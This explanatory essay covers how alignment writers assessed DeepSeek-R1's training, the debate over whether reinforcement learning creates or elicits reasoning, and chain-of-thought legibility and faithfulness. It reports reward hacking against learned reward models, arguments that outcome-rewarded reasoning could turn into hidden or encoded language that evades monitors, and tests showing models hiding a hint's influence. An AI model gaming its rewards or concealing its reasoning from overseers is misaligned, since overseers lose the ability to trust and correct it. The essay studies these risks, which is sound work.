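# How Alignment Forum and LessWrong writers read DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

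## What DeepSeek released and how it was trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek published it with open weights, so anyone could download, run and retrain it. The company also released a more experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, six smaller models, and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on how it had trained them all. The journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement on the data and on experiments missing from the January paper.

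Many people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, discussed the release on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public forum, and the Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 and maintains it on the same code and database as LessWrong. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, explained that the sites were linked so that newcomers could join in while established researchers still had somewhere to talk among themselves.

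Everything on the Alignment Forum, including comments, also appears automatically on LessWrong. A LessWrong post or comment appears on the Forum only if a Forum member or administrator promotes it, or if a non-member submits it and it is accepted, a decision that takes up to three days. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* from 2021, only 50 to 100 members can post directly and promote other people's work. A piece on the Alignment Forum therefore either comes from a vetted specialist or was approved by someone who screens for the site, while a piece found only on LessWrong may be a careful experiment or a passing thought. Neither site referees papers the way a journal does.

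### OpenAI's o1 and its hidden method

People generally compared R1 with o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning during training, and also with more time spent reasoning on each question. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 got 74% of the questions right on a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

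OpenAI said only that it had trained o1 with a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. It published a few examples of the model's chain of thought but otherwise showed users only a summary written by the model. Its reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to keep the reasoning free of training pressure so that the company could monitor it. Other groups had meanwhile tried grading individual reasoning steps, searching over possible solutions, and reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek judged that none of these methods had matched o1's general reasoning performance.

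### R1-Zero: a score for the answer and none for the reasoning

R1-Zero is the simpler of DeepSeek's two models. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which means it had learned only to predict text, in this case from 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek skipped the usual next step, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen example texts. DeepSeek's researchers argue in the *Nature* supplement that human solutions can hold a model back because people tend to leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work.

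In each round of training, the software put a problem with a known answer into a short template, with instructions to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. DeepSeek deliberately left out advice on how to reason, to see what the training would produce without it. The model wrote many complete attempts at the problem, called rollouts, and a program scored each one. The training algorithm then made the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

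The score had two parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether a math answer matched the reference or a program passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between the required tags. Both are verifiable rewards, meaning that a fixed check computes them without the judgment of a person or neural network. The accuracy reward is also an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final answer. R1-Zero had no process reward, which would also grade the intermediate steps, so a rollout that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning received the same accuracy reward as one that derived it properly.

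The choice of reward also limited which problems DeepSeek could use. According to the supplement, its reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics set because it had no reliable way to mark them. The science questions have four to eight options, so a model guessing at random would earn the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

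R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0%. When DeepSeek had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for the September version of o1 using the same method. But the 15.6% was the raw base model's score, and DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek had already made from the same base, scored 39.2%. The January figures below are the percentage of single attempts that were correct, except for Codeforces, a programming contest site, which uses a chess-style rating.

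| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 71.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |

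R1-Zero came close to o1 in mathematics but was well behind it in programming. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Test questions may also have leaked into V3's training text. DeepSeek deleted passages that shared ten-word runs with the tests, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner check because it came out after R1 finished training. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, so the near-parity in mathematics looks real.

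During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not directly rewarded for length. It also began to recheck its earlier steps, most famously in a passage that DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

### GRPO, with a worked example

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on the scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced GRPO a year earlier to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use on V3. But the DeepSeekMath training started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and it took its scores from a learned reward model. It also capped each rollout at 1,024 tokens, compared with 32,768 in a later run of the R1-Zero recipe on a 32-billion-parameter model.

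GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same problem. If the model writes $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose there are 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used in that 32-billion-parameter run, and 4 of them reach the right answer. Leave the format reward aside, so that the 4 correct rollouts get 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training pushes the 4 up and the 12 down, and the pushes cancel in total, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 both come to about 6.9. Other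 splits work out like this:

| Correct out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success in a group and discourages a lone failure equally strongly. The model learns nothing from the groups in the top and bottom rows, where all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 succeed, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.) If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no success, since 0.99 to the sixteenth power is roughly 0.85. In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert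 says that many later developers responded by keeping only problems that the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time, and that some discard the all-right and all-wrong groups and refill the batch.

The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's first attempts, with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems, and the responses became repetitive as they got longer. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity, but size cannot be the only cause, because the same kind of training raised Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME.

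With the advantages in hand, GRPO adjusts the model to maximise this quantity, averaged over problems:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the older snapshot that generated it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek uses each set of rollouts for several updates. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the snapshot generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and the software split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each one, so by the last batch the model differed from the snapshot.

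The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, for example, the objective for a correct rollout with advantage +1.73 stops rising once the rollout is 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled. For a wrong rollout, it stops rising once the probability has fallen to 0.8 times its original value. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If an update accidentally makes a correct rollout *less* likely, the clip does not limit the correction.

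The last term, $\beta D_i$, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy. Here $D_i = x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the rollout divided by the current model's. $D_i$ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and only 0.001 in the 32-billion-parameter run, where it also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. That run lasted more than 10,000 steps, so DeepSeek replaced the reference at least 25 times. The penalty therefore slowed the drift without keeping the final model close to the base model.

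*DeepSeekMath* also specifies that, under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a false start in a successful rollout as much as the step that solved the problem, and discourages a sound step in a failed rollout as much as the error. It favors useful steps only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

The clip comes from PPO, an older method that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and that had become the standard for training language models with reinforcement learning. When developers use PPO on language models, they also train a value model, a second network, typically about as large as the first, that predicts from a half-finished response how much reward it will receive. GRPO drops this network and uses the group's mean instead. According to Lambert's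 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this means keeping one fewer full set of model weights in memory. DeepSeek adds that value models work poorly for long reasoning, since the model may later correct a response that seems wrong halfway through. PPO also usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at each token, which can discourage long responses. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward.

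GRPO made DeepSeek's training run cheaper and left less to tune, but it does not by itself explain R1's success. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and found PPO considerably worse at its common default setting but nearly level after careful tuning. Lambert also points to Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication from February 2025 that used plain PPO and left out the drift penalty.

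### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. It also followed instructions badly, scoring 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of obeying formatting instructions, compared with V3's 86.1%. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand starter examples with long chains of thought. It generated them largely with R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable form, and had V3 and human annotators rework them into a conversational first-person style.
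2. It ran the same reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled several answers per problem from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. To these it added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like. Then it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that afresh on the combined set.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning mixed verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

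The third-stage fine-tuning set had 804,745 samples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, the score rose from 17.1% for R1-Zero, through three intermediate checkpoints, to 34.4% for R1.

In the last stage, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary of each response, while the harmlessness reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. The claim that DeepSeek did not score the reasoning is therefore true of R1-Zero but not of R1. DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning for its language and harmlessness, and also trained it by imitation in stages one and three.

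DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned six existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and did no reinforcement learning on them. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, and the smallest scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the same base model trained to imitate R1's outputs scored 72.6%. For a model of that size, imitating a stronger reasoner worked far better than direct reinforcement learning and took much less computing.

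### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

DeepSeek's researchers also reported which methods had failed, but cautioned that others might still make them work. One was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. They had the model break its answers into parts so that a search guided by a value model could explore different continuations. But text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. When they capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and they could not train a value model accurate enough to guide it. Search did help a finished model answer questions, but it did not help them train a better model.

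Process rewards failed for different reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one is right. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labelling does not scale. DeepSeek knew the approach well, having earlier adapted GRPO to process rewards in *DeepSeekMath*. But the January paper gives no measurements for either failure, so its account is testimony from an experienced team and rather weak evidence against the methods themselves.

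The remaining objection to process rewards is reward hacking. Under heavy training, a model tends to find responses that score well without being good. This problem applies to any learned reward model, and it is why R1-Zero used none. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. A checker that compares an answer with a known solution leaves much less room for reward hacking, and DeepSeek found that a language model could also do the comparing safely, as long as the answers were short and definite. It had no such check for essays and other open-ended writing, so it used learned reward models for them in R1's final stage.

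## Did reinforcement learning create the reasoning or bring it out?

Apart from test scores, DeepSeek had two pieces of evidence that R1-Zero had taught itself to reason: a graph of its response length and a passage from one of its chains of thought. The passage comes from a checkpoint partway through training. The problem was to find, for $a > 1$, the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

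The model squared both sides twice and reached $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* claimed that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach. According to the paper, the researchers supplied only the incentives, and the model developed its problem-solving strategies autonomously. The paper also described the growth in response length as an intrinsic development, not the result of outside adjustment.

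The passage is weak evidence. The algebra before the interruption is correct, the second attempt starts with the same squaring, and the excerpt ends before an answer, so readers cannot tell whether the re-evaluation helped. The word counts in the later supplement are better evidence. Three people listed reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The counts show that R1-Zero came to write this way more often, but they don't show where the habit came from.

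### What LessWrong writers made of it

Within days of the release, the alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland wrote on LessWrong that "reasoning is easy". Hoogland had earlier listed several hypotheses about how o1 worked, and took R1 as a sign that the simplest one might be right: let the model guess, check the answer, and reinforce whatever worked, with no apparent need for process rewards or tree search.

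Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and reposts it on LessWrong, liked the aha moment but thought people should have expected it, because the model has to think in text and the text it learned from is full of people checking their work and trying other approaches. If those strategies earn reward, reinforcement learning will find them.

LessWrong also carried a translation of the technical part of a Chinese closed-door discussion about DeepSeek. Participants said that GRPO works only if the base model is already smart, since it may take a dozen attempts to get one right answer. They also traced R1-Zero's self-reflection to the base model, specifically to annealing, the last phase of pretraining, when developers usually switch to higher-quality text. One participant doubted that ordinary internet text could produce self-reflection without annealing.

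These views are fairly compatible. Guess and check may be all that the training needs, provided that the pretrained model can already make good guesses. DeepSeek moved towards this position too. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. It adds that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and could therefore produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

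DeepSeek reports that it used only crawled text in the annealing phase and added no synthetic data on purpose, though some of the crawled pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers are very unlikely to include o1's reasoning, because V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, before OpenAI announced o1.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

If Mowshowitz and the discussion's participants were right, base models should already show some self-reflection. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study from Sea AI Lab published on 7 February, tested for this. The researchers used 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, spread evenly over its five difficulty levels. Each base model answered every problem eight times at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the output is), for a total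 of 40,000 responses per model. The researchers searched these for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again", but left out "wait" because it does not always signal reflection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found such phrases in every model family they tested except Llama 3. The Qwen2.5 models, which most open replications of R1-Zero had used as their starting point, produced them most often. Replications that reported an aha moment in Qwen may therefore have been describing behavior that was present before reinforcement learning began.

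Much of this reflection did no good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes confirmed a right answer or repaired a wrong one, but it also introduced errors into correct work and sometimes rechecked in circles without ever finishing. In the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version, most of the reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended with a wrong answer. The researchers called this superficial self-reflection. (It doesn't follow that reflecting caused the errors, since hard questions would tend to produce both.)

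The pilot study left out an important model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which became R1-Zero. Six weeks later, much the same team tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), using 500 MATH questions and R1-Zero's own template. V3-Base reflected fairly often, and its responses included "Aha" and "wait". In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it inserted an awkward silence, wrote that it was overthinking, and tried again. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflective responses were not reliably more accurate.

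This is close to decisive evidence for a narrow point, that reinforcement learning made the aha moment much more common in DeepSeek's model but did not create it.

### Why the responses got longer

In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also examined response length with a small training run, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on a puzzle called Countdown. The model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target, which usually takes several tries. The reward was 0 for an answer the program could not parse, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 1 for a correct answer.

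For the first 88 steps, the model mostly earned the easy 0.1 reward. Its responses became shorter because training suppressed long attempts that reached the length limit before answering. Then it began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations, and its responses lengthened. The researchers concluded that response length results from the reward, and that training gradually turns superficial reflection into useful reflection. In a second run, on mathematics problems, the number of reflective phrases did not rise and fall with response length, though that run was unfinished when they published.

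*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found another cause of longer responses in GRPO itself. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In the earlier example of 4 correct answers out of 16, a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 500 tokens long, each token gets −0.58/500, or −0.00116. If it is 5,000 tokens long, each token gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers gradually get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favors shorter ones.

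Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each version. Length rose with reward in both cases, but under ordinary GRPO, length kept rising after reward began to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy did not fall.

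It is unclear whether this bias affected R1-Zero, because DeepSeek has not published its training code. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. But PPO's formula doesn't either, and all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues checked divide by length anyway. If the bias did affect R1-Zero, it would explain some of the extra length of its responses but none of its improvement on the AIME.

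The same paper gives a reason to discount some of the gains in replications. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question, but 0.0% when the question was in R1-Zero's template. Training that starts from the template will therefore show a huge improvement, much of which is just the recovery of performance lost to the template. As one would expect from the closed-door discussion, Llama-3.2-3B, which was weak at mathematics, gained very little from reinforcement learning until the researchers had pretrained it further on mathematical text.

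### Base and trained models over many attempts

Counting phrases cannot show whether a trained model solves problems that its base model cannot. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving both models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is $p$, then its chance of at least one success is

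$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose there are only two problems, A and B. The base model solves each of them once in a hundred attempts. Training raises the rate on A to 80% but drives the rate on B to zero:

| | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt and far worse over 256. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this reversal on every benchmark and in every model family they tried. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero's recipe to open base models. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.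 In a training run of their own, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They found the same pattern on programming and visual problems.

A base model with hundreds of tries might get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. With one ambiguous case left out, five of the six problems had at least one valid solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain correct solutions in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

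The researchers also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and concluded that the base model could easily have written them, though they checked only two problems. Distillation, by contrast, produced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on R1's outputs, that scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. This fits DeepSeek's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model improved more from imitating R1 than from reinforcement learning.

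Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods leave a model bounded by its base model. One good reply is that the training they studied could have been too short to show what longer training produces. The programming model they tested had trained for 832 steps, whereas R1-Zero's use of "wait" rose sharply only after step 8,000. When they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, and they left open whether a model with much more training would eventually overtake its base. Their main experiments also did not compare R1-Zero with V3-Base, the comparison that matters most here.

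Long training could also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model in stages. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, GRPO will almost never have a success to reinforce. But practice on easier problems might raise that rate to once in 100, which is often enough for GRPO to work. The natural way to attempt this is with a curriculum, which orders the training problems, usually from easier to harder. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that such training can give a model abilities its base model lacks.

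Whether an ability was "already in the base model" also depends on how many attempts count as realistic, since, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. For most purposes they used up to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. But a user who does not know the answer has no way to pick the one good response out of a thousand. Small differences in reliability also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a hundred steps about once in 37,000 tries, while one at 99.9% will do it nine times in ten. Someone who wants the task done would call that a new ability, even if the base model could already do each step.

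The evidence from 2025 supports the view that reinforcement learning brought out existing reasoning in the small models and short runs that outside researchers could afford. For DeepSeek's much larger run, the evidence shows that self-reflection came from pretraining, but it doesn't settle whether the solutions to the hardest problems did too.

### How far the method would reach

A commenter on Hoogland's post raised a different limit. Guess and check requires a way to check answers, which mostly exists for what the commenter called toy technical problems. The commenter thought skill at those problems was unlikely to spread to everything else, and saw no clear sign yet that it had. The commenter added that this restricts how developers can generate the training data, but that other models can still learn cheaply from the data once it exists.

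A similar exchange followed another LessWrong post, which compared language models with DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it by training only against itself. The post suggested that language models might also surpass their predecessors by learning without human examples, and that safety researchers had stopped taking the comparison seriously enough. One reply was that Go has a reward no player can cheat and an endless supply of games, and that few other domains have either.

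DeepSeek's figures mostly support the cautious side. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and the ordinary chat model V3 scored 70.0%. R1-Zero had no training in following instructions, so its low score exaggerates the problem. R1 reached 87.6%, but only after supervised fine-tuning and a last stage with learned reward models, and that stage alone added 25 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on such fixes because checking them is slow. Its researchers expected models trained this way to surpass humans wherever a reliable checker exists, and regarded tasks like writing as an open challenge.

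ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives some evidence of transfer. On the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, which uses unfamiliar puzzles so that memorization doesn't help, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 15.8%, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o and 20.5% for o1 at its lowest setting. ARC Prize inferred that supervised fine-tuning is unnecessary where answers are easy to verify but necessary for breadth. Two models are limited evidence for that conclusion. The foundation also considers its puzzles similar to the mathematics and code on which DeepSeek trained, which weakens the evidence of transfer.

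On LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described a more ambitious prospect, in which each problem a reasoning model solves can become training data for the next model, so that gains build on one another. But Gwern cautioned that until such training was shown to transfer to distant tasks, it might raise benchmark scores only once before progress returned to its usual pace. Mowshowitz's doubt came from reading R1's chains of thought, which looked to him like an ordinary person's reasoning, done quickly and with a great deal of knowledge. If more computing power alone were about to take the process far beyond that, he expected to see some hint of it already. He held this view loosely, and allowed that doing many simple things well might be enough.

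AI systems have since gone far beyond toy problems, both in research mathematics and in paid freelance work. That progress counts against any forecast that reasoning models would stall soon after R1, but it is much weaker evidence about R1-Zero's recipe. Mathematics suits the method unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Freelance projects are a fairer test of how widely the method works because people judge the results. But developers can also improve a model through pretraining, human examples, learned reward models and better tools, and even R1 needed more than verifiable rewards to become a good general assistant. Mowshowitz doubted what more computing power would do for the simple recipe alone, and results from models that combine several methods cannot show whether he was right.

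## Can the model's written reasoning be read and trusted?

Readers can learn how R1 reasons from its chains of thought only if the text is legible, meaning that a person can read and understand it, and faithful, meaning that it shows what determined the answer. A chain of thought can have one property without the other. Fluent algebra is unfaithful if the model took its answer from a hint and wrote the algebra to hide that. A jumble of English and Chinese may be faithful if every fragment contributed to the answer. Alignment researchers want both properties because they hope to catch a model planning something harmful by reading its reasoning.

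### The argument that R1 inherited

The argument began with o1 in late 2024, when the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued on the Alignment Forum that its training made language models less safe than they might have been. When a user asks GPT-4 to think step by step, the model reads its own working much as it reads any other text, because nobody has trained it to write clever prompts for itself. If the working helps, it helps mainly through its meaning. o1's training instead rewards any text that leads to better answers, whether that text is sound reasoning or wording that happens to push the network in a useful direction. In principle, the model could develop a private language.

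A commenter hoped that grading individual steps would prevent this. Demski replied that a grader rewarding readable text would only ensure that the text looked readable, and could miss patterns hidden in it. Having another model paraphrase the reasoning might scramble such patterns, but only if that model could vary the wording enough.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, also argued that once developers reward final results, nobody can assume that a model's chain of thought represents its true reasoning. Its author was not worried about chains of thought from models that had learned to imitate human text, since such models have little reason to plan ahead or mislead.

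One commenter disagreed, arguing that written reasoning gets more ability out of the same underlying model, so less of the work is hidden. Another objected that the text is only a projection of computation that is as opaque as ever. The first commenter granted that written reasoning isn't automatically faithful, but thought making it so was an easier problem than working out what happens inside a huge network. Defenders of written reasoning also pointed to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), a LessWrong post which accepts that chains of thought don't always reflect how a model solved a problem but argues that this doesn't justify sweeping distrust of them.

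Much of the disagreement was about which systems to compare. The defender agreed that reinforcement learning makes a given model riskier. But the defender was comparing two equally capable systems, and preferred the one with a weaker text generator that reasons at length in words to the one with a stronger generator that does all its reasoning internally. The post's author rejected that comparison, arguing that the first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of capability at all.

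### Language mixing and leftover text

Both sides could cite R1 as evidence. OpenAI had shown users only summaries of o1's reasoning, whereas anyone could read R1's in full, and most of it was in plain English or Chinese. Mowshowitz was among those who welcomed this. But R1-Zero, which was trained without a reward for readable reasoning, sometimes mixed the two languages within one chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training on multilingual text, mostly English and Chinese.

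For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

When the target language is English, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns 0.9, which DeepSeek added to the other rewards. Even a small difference in this score can matter under GRPO. A group of 16 correct rollouts would otherwise provide no training signal, but with this score added, the rollouts with the highest share of English words get a positive advantage and the others get a negative one.

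DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language consistency steadily worsened without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable output.

We would expect that small loss from Demski's argument if some of the language mixing was useful. We would also expect it if the model had picked up the habits of bilingual people making rough notes, and the reward forced it to write more formally.

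Gwern offered a more mundane account of the odd text in such transcripts. Hard problems take a lot of exploration, and most attempts fail, so developers let the model ramble and keep the attempts that reach the right answer, including any odd text in them. Gwern compared this to game-playing programs that jitter while they wait for the ball to come back. The jitter barely changes the score, so training does little to remove it, and penalizing it too early can produce a program that never moves. Similarly, if only one transcript in a thousand is usable, a strict rule about acceptable reasoning could leave none. Gwern suggested letting the model solve problems any way it can at first and teaching it to solve them properly later.

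GRPO fits this account well because it reinforces every token in a correct rollout equally. If a stray phrase is as common in wrong rollouts as in right ones, its upward and downward updates roughly cancel, so training doesn't remove it. A reader may then mistake useless text for reasoning or a code. Gwern added that the model can leave out steps a reader would need, which is a bigger problem for anyone monitoring it.

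Some readers had a similar impression of R1 itself. In *Reasoning Model CoT faithfulness idea*, a LessWrong writer compared R1's reasoning with its answers and felt that something was hidden, which the writer attributed to training rather than intention. The writer proposed a remedy similar to Demski's paraphrasing. A second model would reword correct chains of thought and add harmless noise, such as odd punctuation or a change of language. Developers would then fine-tune R1 on the versions that still led it to the right answer.

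### Testing whether R1 admits to using a hint

Researchers can't directly observe a large network's true reasons for an answer, so they test faithfulness by planting a reason. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They kept the cases where a model changed its answer to D after the cue was added. A second language model then judged whether the chain of thought indicated that the cue had changed the answer. Repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

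The first version, shared on LessWrong in January 2025, covered reasoning models from Qwen and Google. A later version added R1, which mentioned the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. That comparison is informative because both models come from the same base. Longer reasoning might mention more cues simply because it mentions more of everything, but the reasoning models still did better on a combined measure that also counted false claims of influence.

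To look for a cause, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to act as a reward model and score pairs of responses, one admitting the cue and one hiding it. GPT-4o strongly preferred those that hid it. A grader who doesn't know that the model changed its answer may mistake an honest admission for confusion. This reverses part of Demski's worry, since rewarding only the answer may leave the reasoning more honest than rewarding text that people like. The evidence is indirect, though. Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers used, and DeepSeek did put some pressure on R1's reasoning.

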